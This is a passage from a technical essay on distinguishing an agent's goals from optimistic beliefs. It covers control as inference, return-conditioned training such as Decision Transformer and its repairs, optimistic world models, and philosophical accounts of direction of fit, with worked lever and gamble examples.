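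Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The agent would maximise its expected reward by always pulling the lever, and its entropy by pulling half the time. The best compromise is to pull 65.9 per cent of the time. The agent still expects a pull to succeed with probability 0.8. In longer problems, working backwards from the last step to find the best policy gives the second rule, r + E[V].

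This procedure is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member of a more convenient family. Levine's family contains only the futures the agent could bring about by changing its policy. This restriction does not follow from conditioning on success, so the modeller has to add it. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) states it as an assumption that the agent believes it has no control over the dynamics except through its actions. We can therefore use the mathematics to work out how an agent with a goal and unbiased beliefs would forecast, but not whether training produces such agents.

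Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, build the same restriction into active inference, for agents that plan with a fixed model. They require the probability of arriving in a state to equal the total probability flowing into it from earlier states and actions. If the agent pulls the lever with probability π, its forecast of success has to be

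0.8 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π

The agent can raise this forecast only by pulling more often, and never above 0.8. Anything no policy can influence becomes a constant and drops out of the calculation.

The agent that conditions on success breaks this rule. It pulls 65 per cent of the time, so its forecast of success before it acts should be 0.59. Its actual forecast is 150 out of 200, or 0.75, which is higher than its policy can achieve.

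### Similar behaviour, different forecasts

Let us add a second event that the agent likes just as much, such as afternoon sunshine. Its probability is 0.3, and neither agent can influence it. Exact conditioning multiplies the 0.3 by 3 and leaves the other 0.7 alone, so its forecast is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 0.5625. The agent with frozen dynamics forecasts 0.3.

| | Agent that tilts everything | Agent with frozen dynamics |
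|---|---|---|
| How often it pulls | 65% | 65.9% |
| Forecast of success after a pull | 0.923 | 0.8 |
| Forecast of success without a pull | 0.429 | 0.2 |
| Forecast of success before acting | 0.75 | 0.595 |
| Forecast of sunshine | 0.5625 | 0.3 |

An observer would need tens of thousands of trials to reliably tell 65 per cent from 65.9 per cent, but could see the difference in the forecasts immediately.

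The near match in behaviour depends on the example. When the differences in value are small, log E[exp V] is close to the average of V plus half its variance, so the optimistic rule gives a bonus to uncertain actions. Pulling and not pulling are equally uncertain here, since one succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other fails with probability 0.8. Both get about the same bonus, so it has little effect on the choice. In the gamble, only one option is uncertain, so the two rules lead to very different behaviour.

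It might seem that an observer could at least identify the optimistic agent by its reckless gambling. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, show why this fails. They study a family of agents that differ in their attitude to risk. With the sign of their parameter reversed, the family's rule is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/k) log E[exp(k × V(s′))]

As k approaches 0, this becomes the standard rule r + E[V], and the agent is neutral about risk. It avoids risk when k is negative and seeks it when k is positive. As k approaches 1, its policy becomes that of exact conditioning. Yet every agent in the family evaluates its policy under the true dynamics, so an agent that likes risk and knows it will probably lose can gamble exactly as often as one that is almost certain it will win. To tell them apart, we would have to ask each how likely it is to win.

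The two rules agree when every action has only one possible result, because an agent that knows the state and the action has nothing left to be optimistic about. An investigator can therefore tell the rules apart only by testing the agent on outcomes that are still uncertain after the action.

### Why someone else has to set the action

The agent with frozen dynamics has no bias, yet before it acts it gives success a probability of 0.595. An agent that chose at random would succeed half the time. The forecast is higher because it takes into account the agent's goal, which makes the agent likely to pull the lever. The forecast is also correct, since the agent would succeed 59.5 per cent of the time over many trials. If we compared it with the random agent's success rate, we would find a shift of 0.39 in log-odds and wrongly call it optimism. If the goal were strong enough to make the agent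 pull every time, the shift would grow to 1.39, although the forecast of 0.8 would still be correct.

Asking for a forecast after the agent has chosen does not fully solve the problem, because its choice may reflect something it knows. Suppose a light is on half the days, and the lever works with probability 0.95 when it is on and 0.65 when it is off. An agent that pulls only when the light is on will succeed on 95 per cent of its pulls, so a forecast of 0.95 is accurate. An investigator who hasn't noticed the light, and has measured an average success rate of 0.8 across all days, may conclude that the agent is overconfident.

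If a coin toss decides whether the agent pulls, the choice no longer depends on the light. The agent can still see the light, so it should forecast 0.95 on some days and 0.65 on others, which average 0.8. The investigator should make sure the agent knows the coin decided. Otherwise the agent might treat the pull as a sign of something it had noticed earlier.

The controllability test therefore uses action-fixed forecasts. For an action a that someone else has set,

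tilt = log-odds of the agent's forecast given a − log-odds supported by its evidence given a

The forecast after a pull by the agent that conditions on success has odds of 12 to 1, where the evidence supports 4 to 1. The tilt is ln 12 − ln 4, or 1.10. Its forecast of sunshine has odds of 9 to 7 instead of 3 to 7, also a tilt of 1.10. With frozen dynamics, both tilts are zero.

The evidence in this formula is the agent's own evidence. Milosevic and colleagues point out that when an agent learns its model from experience, it learns from the situations its policy leads to. An agent that has always pulled the lever may have a poor idea of what happens when it doesn't. Some of its action-fixed forecasts would then be wrong without being optimistic.

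### When an agent is wrong about its own control

The main objection to the test is that an agent acts on the control it thinks it has, which may differ from the control it really has. A gambler who wants to roll a six may believe that blowing on the die raises the probability from 1/6 to 1/3, so he blows on it and forecasts 1/3. If we offer him a prize for any number except six, he stops blowing and forecasts 1/6. His forecast of an event he can't influence has changed with his wishes, as an optimist's would.

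However, his forecast has changed only because he changed what he did. If we tell him that he must blow on the die, he will forecast 1/3 for a six whichever numbers win the prize. He has an ordinary goal and a false belief about what blowing does.

The opposite confusion is a greater problem for the test, because a false belief about control can look like a goal. Suppose an agent overestimates how likely its actions are to produce results it likes. It expects a pull to succeed with probability 0.923, but it forecasts sunshine correctly because it knows that it can't affect the weather. An investigator who tested it only on events it can't control, such as sunshine, would find no tilt and might conclude that the state was a goal. This possibility isn't just theoretical, since psychologists have studied such illusions of control in people.

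To deal with both cases, the investigator needs to measure how much control the agent thinks it has by asking for a forecast under each available action. The difference between the forecasts is the effect the agent believes its choice has, which the investigator can compare with the real effect. For the lever, the real effect of pulling is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the die, the gambler believes the effect is 1/6 when it is actually zero.

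The investigator should repeat the questions with the value of the outcome changed, so that success gains the agent nothing or leaves it worse off. The gambler's belief about blowing stays the same, so it is a mistake about cause and effect that doesn't depend on what he wants. The other agent's forecast after a pull falls from 0.923 to 0.8 once it no longer cares about succeeding, so its belief about its own control was biased towards good outcomes. The investigator can therefore measure the tilt by subtracting any error that remains when the agent has no stake in the outcome. The investigator should also assign the stakes at random, because a large prize can be evidence that an outcome is unlikely.

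A harder case is an agent that believes it can influence the lever by willpower as well as by pulling it. Levine describes exact conditioning in similar terms, as though the agent could alter the dynamics but incurred a penalty for departing from the true ones. In the lever example, raising the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.923 adds 0.135 to the expected reward, and the penalty, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.059. No other change would give a larger net gain, so an agent that believed in willpower on these terms would expect a pull to succeed with probability 0.923, the same forecast that exact conditioning produces.

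Setting the lever would not distinguish this agent from a plain optimist, since it could still use its supposed willpower. The investigator could set that too, by telling the agent to concentrate on failure, or could ask about a result already in a sealed envelope. If the agent's forecast still favours the result it prefers, it has no action left through which to pursue its goal, so the forecast is biased even if the agent explains it by its powers.

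### Approximations that bring the tilt back

Some active inference agents have biased forecasts by design, like the second of Parr and Friston's maze rats. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference in general as using a biased model that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled", whereas control as inference keeps its model of the world separate from the agent's goals.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) instead analyses agents with separate, fixed preferences, like the first rat. Such an agent should pass the test, because its forecast for any plan depends only on what it has learned about the world.

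However, many practical systems can't calculate exactly over all possible futures. They often use the mean-field approximation, which treats some unknown quantities as independent even when they are not. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), for instance, applies mean-field methods to future states and observations as well as past ones, and Milosevic and colleagues describe a mean-field treatment of the future as common in the field.

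Kandemir and Çelikok find that this shortcut can undo Levine's correction. They analyse control as inference for an agent that holds one distribution over the rules of its world and a separate one over the states it will pass through. If nothing forces the predicted states to follow the predicted rules, the best solution tilts the dynamics towards high-value states.

The approximation also introduces an error unrelated to value. An agent that is unsure about the dynamics should take an ordinary average of the possible probabilities, but the mean-field solution uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes a root. Suppose the agent thinks a pull's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7. The ordinary average is 0.8. The geometric means for success and failure are 0.794 and 0.173, which rescale to a forecast of 0.821 for success. If success also has a weight of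 3, the forecast rises to 0.932. In log-odds, the averaging adds 0.14 and the reward adds 1.10. Only the shift from the reward is a tilt, and the investigator can isolate it by repeating the question when success is worth nothing and comparing the forecasts.

A mean-field method makes an agent optimistic when preferences enter the same calculation as the predicted states and the dynamics are free to change. If the modeller instead calculates the forecast for each plan first and compares it with the preferences afterwards, the preferences can't distort the forecast, even with a mean-field method.

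In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) call the same problem "optimistic inference". When an agent infers its actions and future states together, its solution can rely on lucky events that its policy can't produce. They show that adding the terms that make an active inference agent seek information does not remove this problem. The agent also needs the planning correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and others proposed in 2024, which penalises uncertainty about its actions. Nuijten and colleagues show that, with this correction, the basic problem becomes maximising expected reward.

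That result requires the predicted states to follow the true dynamics. In the lever example, if we add the penalty but leave the forecast after each action free to change, the agent pulls every time and still expects success with probability 0.923. An investigator can't assume that correcting an agent's planning has also corrected its forecasts.

Nuijten and colleagues also compared agents with and without the planning correction, both lacking the terms for seeking information, in three grid worlds over 1,000 episodes. In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, the uncorrected agent succeeded in 51.9 per cent of episodes and the corrected one in 54.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. In RockSample, where the agent can collect valuable rocks or leave for a fixed reward, both agents always left, so they earned the same amount. In Wumpus World, a search for gold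 among hidden dangers, the correction raised the success rate, but only from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent. These results suggest that an error in how an agent reasons about luck can have little effect on its success.

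## Do trained agents expect luck to favour them?

For the agents above, we could tell from the equations whether wanting an outcome changed a forecast. This is harder with a trained network, but one common training method works much like conditioning on success. In return-conditioned training, researchers record an agent's behaviour, good and bad, and label each episode with its return, the total reward the agent earned. They train a network to predict the agent's actions given the return. Then they give the network a high return as input and carry out the actions it predicts.

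The best-known example is Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021), which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it runs. The user sets a target return, say 100, and the network predicts an action from the target and everything that has happened so far. If the action earns 30, the target drops to 70 for the next step, and this repeats until the episode ends.

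This goes wrong when returns depend partly on chance. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The other always yields 10. If we ask the network for 100, it takes the gamble. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 tries of each action. About ten episodes returned 100, all of them gambles. The other 990 or so gambles are labelled 0, so they don't affect what the network does when the target is 100.

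Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it may not contain a forecast of winning. Its choice to gamble doesn't show that it expects to win, because a risk-loving agent that knew the odds would make the same choice. The optimism is in the episodes it imitates, where every gamble pays off. We can apply the controllability test only to a network that also predicts what will happen next.

The problem also depends on how predictable the environment is. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return-conditioned training finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including that actions have almost fully predictable results. Most standard benchmarks at the time met that condition, which helped hide the problem.

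### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues' remedy, which they call dichotomy of control, replaces the return with a summary of the future that may carry information about the agent's actions but none about luck. It works as follows:

1. During training, an extra network reads a whole recorded episode, including what happened later, and compresses it into a summary z.
2. The policy learns to predict each action from z and the history up to that point.
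3. Training removes from z anything that would help to predict the next reward or state once the history and the action are known.
4. Another network learns V(z), the average return of the episodes that share a summary.
5. When the agent has to act, it samples many possible summaries, picks the one with the highest V(z), and follows the policy for it.

The third step does the real work. Yang and colleagues write it as a condition on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

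MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0

The same condition applies to the next reward. In the example, z may record "gambled" or "took the sure 10", but not "gambled and won". "Gambled" has a value of 1 and "took the sure 10" has a value of 10, so the agent takes the sure 10.

The condition means that the probability of the next state, given an action, is the same whichever goal z the agent is pursuing. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) then equals the agent's actual average return, provided that the recordings match the real environment and training adds no errors.

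Their simplest test has two levers. When the better lever pays off with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the agent in the recordings pulls the better one only 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 pulls, each lever therefore produces about 90 wins, so a return-conditioned agent asked for a win pulls each lever half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Dichotomy of control came close to the best possible average of 0.9, and remained near the optimum when the researchers varied the odds.

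Another test used Frozen Lake, in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. With fairly good recordings, in which 30 per cent of actions were random, dichotomy of control and Decision Transformer performed about equally well. At 50 per cent, dichotomy of control did better. At 70 per cent, it still performed reasonably well, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation of the recordings. On simulated robots with added noise, dichotomy of control generally beat Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid body.

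A simpler method, which limits how much information z carries about the future without distinguishing choices from chance, did about as well on some of these tasks. However, its performance depended on how strict the limit was, and it failed on one robot task when the limit was set wrong.

### Does imitating success make an agent worse?

In the lever test, return-conditioned training nearly tripled the average reward, from the 0.18 earned by the agent in the recordings to 0.5, though that is still far below 0.9. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this kind of training can't lower an agent's success rate if the agent exactly imitates the actions from its successful episodes. When the method fails, it barely changes the agent's behaviour. For example, with levers that pay off 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, an agent that started by pulling each equally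 often would raise its success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

This can be true even though the agent in Yang and colleagues' example gives up a sure 10, because "success" there means a return of 100. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, conditioning on 100 doubles the chance of getting it, from 0.005 to 0.01, but cuts the average return from 5.5 to 1. Russo warns of this danger when people define success as a return above some threshold, because the threshold may not match what they want.

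Russo also distinguishes the successful episodes, which contain both good actions and lucky events, from the episodes that result from imitating those actions. The new policy "cannot re-create the luck", so an investigator who used the successful episodes to estimate how well it would do would be too optimistic, even though the policy had improved. The two kinds of episode match when the actions alone determine what happens next, as when a language model adds words to a text.

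### Two other repairs from 2022

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes another gamble, which returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, alongside a safe action that always returns 1. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 were gambles. An agent asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. More recordings don't help, because the proportion stays the same.

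Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned agent can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. The controllability test relies on nearly the same distinction, but they arrived at it by asking which goals an agent can reliably achieve. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help predict chance events. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the agent on those averages.

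They compared it with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action cautiously. The best possible average score on every task was 1. In the game 2048, players slide and merge numbered tiles.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

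Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, since the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2. In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all five million frames of data than with 5 per cent of them. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER still gives the agent only an average return, so it can blend two very different ways of behaving that earn the same average.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied simulated driving in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest task, the agent drives behind a car that brakes hard half the time and speeds away the other half, and the agent can't tell in advance which will happen. When they asked Decision Transformer for the highest return in its training data, it crashed every time the car in front braked.

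They also tested Trajectory Transformer, which predicts both states and actions and searches its predictions for a good plan. With an aggressive search, it succeeded in 91.7 per cent of trials. Its crashes came from choosing predicted futures in which both cars kept going at full speed. This fault differs from a biased forecast, because a network could give braking its correct probability of 0.5 and still crash if the search treats the other car's behaviour as something it can choose. If the follower's action were fixed, the network's forecast would be unbiased.

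To solve this, Villaflor and colleagues train one network to propose the agent's behaviour and another to predict how the world might respond. The planner finds the worst predicted response to each behaviour, then picks the behaviour whose worst case is best. This method succeeded in every trial and earned an average return of 78.5, against 28.5 for Decision Transformer with the highest target. However, it plans as if the world will respond as badly as it plausibly can, so it isn't neutral about luck.

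Decision Transformer also stopped crashing and earned 73.4 once the researchers tuned its target by hand. In a more realistic test in an unfamiliar simulated town, it completed 92 per cent of routes with the highest target and 96 per cent with a tuned one, about the same as Villaflor and colleagues' method. Much of the apparent optimism therefore came from the target it was given. However, finding the right target requires trying several in the environment.

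### Mistaking an action for evidence

A network can also become overconfident when nobody asks it for a high score. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize was, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

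That is a good forecast while the expert is choosing. When the network chooses instead, it has no information about which box is right, so it picks one at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and forecasts with certainty that it will find the prize. The correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the expert were right only 90 per cent of the time, the network would forecast 0.9, which is too high by ln 9, or about 2.2, in log-odds.

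The remedy is to treat the network's own actions as interventions, a term from the study of cause and effect for changes made from outside. The network can then use an action to predict its consequences, but not to infer what was already true when it acted. Ortega and colleagues argue that asking the network to achieve a goal can cause the same problem, because the network may treat the request as evidence about a situation it can't see. The delusion doesn't arise if the network can observe everything the expert knew.

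Self-delusion looks like optimism here only because the expert was good at finding prizes. A network trained on recordings of someone who always opened the wrong box would be certain of getting the frog. The error depends on the habits of the person the network learned from, not on the value of the outcome, so it isn't a tilt by the definition used here.

Sequence models create a problem for the controllability test. An investigator may choose the action by tossing a coin, but the model's input shows only that box 1 was opened, so the model may treat this as the expert's choice. The investigator would have to train the model to handle outside interventions, or first check that it can distinguish them from the expert's actions.

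### World models that are optimistic on purpose

A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action, like table B in active inference. Researchers usually train it to be accurate and then let a policy practise inside it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead trained the world model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. Leaving out constants, each step in the imagined world earns

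log(reward) + log(p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a))

where p is the real probability of the next state and q is the world model's. The second term penalises imagined events that are less likely in reality. Since nobody knows p, a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell real events from imagined ones.

The best world model for this objective multiplies the real probability of each course of events by its return, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the lever example from the control-as-inference calculation, if success returns 3 and failure returns 1, the world model should predict that a pull succeeds with probability 0.923 instead of 0.8. Conditioning on success gave the same forecast.

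Yet the agent won't overrate the lever. The average log reward in its imagined world is 1.014, and subtracting the penalty of 0.059 leaves 0.956, the logarithm of 2.6, which is the true average return of a pull. The two distortions cancel, so an investigator who looked only at how the agent values its actions would miss the bias in its forecast. In longer tasks, the objective never overestimates the logarithm of the true average return but may underestimate it. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, agents trained with an earlier method that left out the logarithm of the reward took risks that lowered their returns.

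They first tried their method on a grid of 100 squares in which random noise pushed the agent towards neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the learned world model, the noise was biased towards the goal. The agent learned the task faster than a standard method that had the correct model, which suggests that the optimism helped it explore.

For a simulated robot that had to push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the gripper before the gripper touched it. For a running robot, the model predicted a higher chance of staying upright after tripping than the robot had in the actual simulation. These simulations had no randomness, so in theory the models should have been accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues' explanation is that a network too small to capture the physics exactly models some of it as random, so its predictions can lean towards good outcomes.

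In the robot experiments, the researchers departed from the theory by removing the penalty from the policy's reward, because it discouraged exploration. This also removed the guarantee against overestimating returns. The method still matched a leading approach that used a model trained for accuracy on three movement tasks, and beat it on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were also more accurate, perhaps because the other approach's policy had learned to exploit errors in its model.

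Here value and belief do share one model, and the two tests give different results. The puck's early movement would fail the controllability test, since the model shifts its prediction of an event that the robot hasn't caused. But where real chance is involved, more data wouldn't remove the shift, because the best solution still multiplies real probabilities by returns. Like the persistent expectation of a full stomach, this state isn't clearly either a goal or an optimistic belief.

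Researchers still build in optimism to encourage exploration. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds an imaginary "heaven" state to the agent's model, which raises the agent's estimate of the return from any policy. The paper proves that the overestimate is limited by an amount that depends on how much time the model predicts the agent will spend in heaven.

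### Do recent world models predict too much success?

Apart from Russo's, the results above on return-conditioned agents and shared models date from 2021 and 2022. By 2026, researchers had found optimism in much larger world models that generate video of what a robot's actions will lead to, although nobody had designed these models to be optimistic. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of such models. The researchers took an action that would succeed and altered it so that it should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or releasing it too early. They then checked whether the video still showed success. Because the researchers set the action, the video is close to an action-fixed forecast.

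Only three of the twelve versions showed the failure more than half the time. The smaller version of one model, DreamDojo, showed it in 48.7 per cent of cases. After further training on mostly successful robot recordings, this fell to 23.1 per cent, while its success at depicting ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92 per cent. Some of the fall may mean that the original model rarely depicted success of any kind. But the larger version depicted only 18 per cent of ordinary tasks correctly before the extra training and still showed just 12.8 per cent of the failures.

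The researchers attribute the bias to the training data, since robot recordings consist mostly of successes. This is therefore a doubtful case of optimism in the sense used here. Success at the task doesn't benefit the models, and a model trained on very few recordings of dropped cups has little evidence about what makes a robot drop one. To test whether the value of an outcome matters, an investigator could train one copy of a model mostly on successes and another mostly on failures. If the second copy predicted too much failure, the cause would be familiarity with the outcome rather than its value. The bias isn't inevitable, since *WorldGym* (2025) reports a world model that reproduced both successful and unsuccessful attempts in a simulator.

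In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding new failures to the training data reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it also made the model more pessimistic about actions that would succeed. Labelling every altered action a failure, including 580 that had worked, also lowered optimism, but left a gap of only 0.103 between the model's values for good and bad actions. The paper's own repair, which tries out altered actions and checks their results, produced a gap of 0.282. However, using the repaired model to choose among several candidate actions brought no clear benefit. Investigators should therefore test forecasts for actions that work as well as for actions that fail, because general pessimism can hide a bias towards success.

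Planning can add optimism even when a model is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. Suppose every action is worth 0, and the model independently misjudges each by +1 or −1 with equal probability. A planner that picks the better-looking of two actions will expect 0.5 on average, and one that picks the best-looking of ten will expect 0.998. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that searching more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially where training data are scarce.

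Researchers developed a check that combines a model's error with how well its training data cover the planner's choices. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed the check fell short of the best available action by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. The realism of the model's videos did not indicate how good the decisions were. A planner tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates, so if an investigator tests only the chosen action, this selection effect will look like an optimistic tilt in the model's beliefs. Testing forecasts for randomly picked actions avoids this problem.

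## Does resistance to evidence show that a state is a goal?

Some of the optimistic world models above would stay optimistic however much data they received, which is how a goal should behave in the update-resistance test. The idea behind this test comes from philosophy. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list and the record both say "butter" but the man buys margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he should go back to the shop, while the detective's mistake is in the record, and he should correct it.

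Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's record, and desires are like the shopping list. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith restated the idea as a claim about what beliefs and desires do, which an experiment could check. For any statement p, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist despite that perception and move the person to make p true.

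So a desire has to survive contrary evidence and lead to action, and the update-resistance test checks only whether it survives. Someone who foresees a stock-market crash, as in Sun and Firestone's example, may ignore all reassuring news, but her certainty won't move her to cause a crash.

### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's criterion misclassifies many ordinary states. In one of their examples, Fred is sure it won't rain, and he stays sure even when he sees black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. By Smith's criterion his state isn't a belief, yet it seems wrong to say that he merely wishes for dry weather. In another, Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the delusions of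 some psychiatric patients and the belief that one is about to fall from a high place, which can persist while one looks at the solid floor.

Desires can also be less persistent than Smith's criterion requires. Sobel and Copp give the example of Sue, who supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then switches to another team. Even if her underlying desire is to be on the winning side, she can only satisfy it by picking a team and wanting it to win, so for a while she does want the 49ers to win. Smith had suggested that a desire might also show itself in a willingness to buy lottery tickets with the desired outcome as the prize. But Sue wouldn't buy such a ticket, because she wants her team to earn its victory.

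Law gives a more serious example of a desire that fades. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that they had become content with poor health because they knew they had less access to care. Law concludes that they had stopped wanting good care. The ratings alone don't establish this, since a woman who compares herself with other women she knows may rate her health highly and still want to see a doctor. But people do sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference.

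Smith said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear, and a tendency doesn't always take effect. Sugar is still soluble when a lump fails to dissolve in saturated water. Law replies that some beliefs don't even have the tendency. He imagines drawing two equal lines on a board with a metre-stick, then adding marks at their ends that make one look longer. The lines now look unequal to him, but he has no inclination to believe that they are.

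An appearance threatens a belief only if the person trusts it, and Sobel and Copp argue that this makes Smith's account circular. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. We could require that the driver believe there is a puddle, but then we would be using belief to explain belief. Requiring the driver to treat the appearance as evidence has the same problem, because judging that something is evidence is itself a belief. We also can't allow just any state with the opposite content, because being content never to have seen Paris can end a desire to see it, and that desire would then wrongly count as a belief.

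Sobel and Copp also reject the idea that beliefs and desires differ only in how they *ought* to respond. If beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some prior difference between them must explain why. They suspect that direction of fit is only a metaphor, and that beliefs and desires differ in the various roles they play, including the inferences they support.

### What an experimenter can control

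Some of these objections matter less for an experiment on a network. The investigator only has to classify an unfamiliar state, not define belief, and can first measure how much a source's messages usually change the network's forecasts. Suppose a message that a machine is broken usually lowers the network's forecast that the machine will work by 2.3 in log-odds. If the same kind of message has no effect when it concerns one particular machine, a general tendency to discount such messages can't explain the difference. This procedure assumes that some of the network's forecasts are ordinary beliefs.

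The investigator can also avoid statements like "2 + 2 = 4", for which there is no contrary evidence. A state with a probability of exactly 1 causes a similar problem, because no evidence can lower that probability under Bayes' rule.

Supplying the evidence directly also prevents the agent from avoiding it. In the foraging simulation by Grimbly and colleagues, the agent with altered preferences learned little about the bodily states it rarely experienced. An observer might have thought that its beliefs about those states resisted evidence, when the agent had encountered hardly any evidence about them.

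Resistance to evidence can still misclassify Fred's belief and Sue's desire. If Fred is stubborn enough, he will keep his belief despite the experimenter's best evidence, and it will look like a goal. Sue's desire will look like a belief because it will fade.

### How quickly should a belief change?

A belief can also look stubborn because it rests on a lot of experience. Suppose a network forecasts how often a lever will pay off by counting. Sajid, Ball and colleagues use the standard rule for this, which adds each new success to one total and each new failure to another. The forecast is the share of successes. If it starts at 0.9 and rests on N observations, then after n failures in a row it will be

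0.9 × N/(N + n)

The table compares two such beliefs with a preference prior that never changes. One belief is based on 90 successes and 10 failures, and the other on 9,000 successes and 1,000 failures.

| New failures | Belief from 100 observations | Belief from 10,000 observations | Fixed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.891 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.818 | 0.90 |
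| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

An investigator who stopped after 100 failures could easily mistake the better-supported belief for a goal, because it would have fallen by only 0.009. But an investigator who can measure that fall accurately can use the formula to calculate N, then use N to predict the rest of the curve. The forecast should be 0.818 after 1,000 failures. If it is, the state is learning at the rate expected from its history. The investigator therefore needs to measure the whole learning curve, not just whether the state persists after a fixed amount of evidence.

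In a simulation by Sajid, Ball and colleagues, two agents revised beliefs about the same fact at very different speeds. The agents had to find a frisbee on a frozen lake of nine squares. The frisbee was in one of two places and a hole was in the other, and the researchers swapped them five times in 500 episodes. After the first swap, an active inference agent recovered in one episode because its model allowed for both arrangements, so it could infer that they had changed. A reinforcement learning agent that kept counts needed about 40 episodes. Later swaps took it longer because its counts had grown, which made its beliefs more resistant to new evidence but did not turn them into goals.

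The investigator should also vary how strong the evidence is. Suppose a network assigns odds of a million to one that a machine works. It then receives independent reports, each ten times as likely if the machine is broken. By Bayes' rule, every report divides the odds by ten. The probability that the machine works is 0.999 after three reports, 0.91 after five, 0.5 after six and 0.09 after seven. Someone who watched only the probability would see a state that seemed unaffected by the evidence and then suddenly collapsed. But the log-odds fall by 2.3 with every report. If the reports were only twice as likely when the machine was broken, each should lower the log-odds by 0.69.

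*A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope follows a different pattern. A "besire" is a state that is both a belief and a desire. In the paper's example, Brown stops believing he will get a pay rise when his boss tells him he won't, but he may go on hoping she will change her mind until he sees his next pay cheque. His hope persists through strong evidence, as a desire would, but not through conclusive evidence. The paper therefore revises Smith's criterion so that one state can count as desire-like at one strength of evidence and belief-like at another. If a network contained a state like Brown's hope, a test that used only one strength of evidence would show only one of these two responses.

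A person may also resist evidence because a belief is useful to hold. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models someone who weighs the benefits of a belief, such as comfort or acceptance by a group, against a penalty for moving away from what she already thinks, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Simple versions of the model qualitatively reproduced confirmation bias and polarisation. A politician in this model might keep a false belief about a policy because giving it up would mean breaking with her party. Her goals would then explain why she keeps the belief, but it would still be a belief about the policy.

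This kind of resistance can look exactly like long experience if all the evidence is bad news. Suppose an agent has seen 90 successes and 10 failures, and gives every new failure a tenth of its proper weight. After 100 new failures, its forecast of success will be 90/110, or 0.818, the same as that of an unbiased agent that started with 900 successes and 100 failures. The two would agree after any number of new failures. If the agents instead saw 100 new successes, the first agent's forecast would rise to 0.95 and the second's to only 0.909, so the investigator should test agents with good news as well as bad.

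### Absent, unattainable or worse than expected

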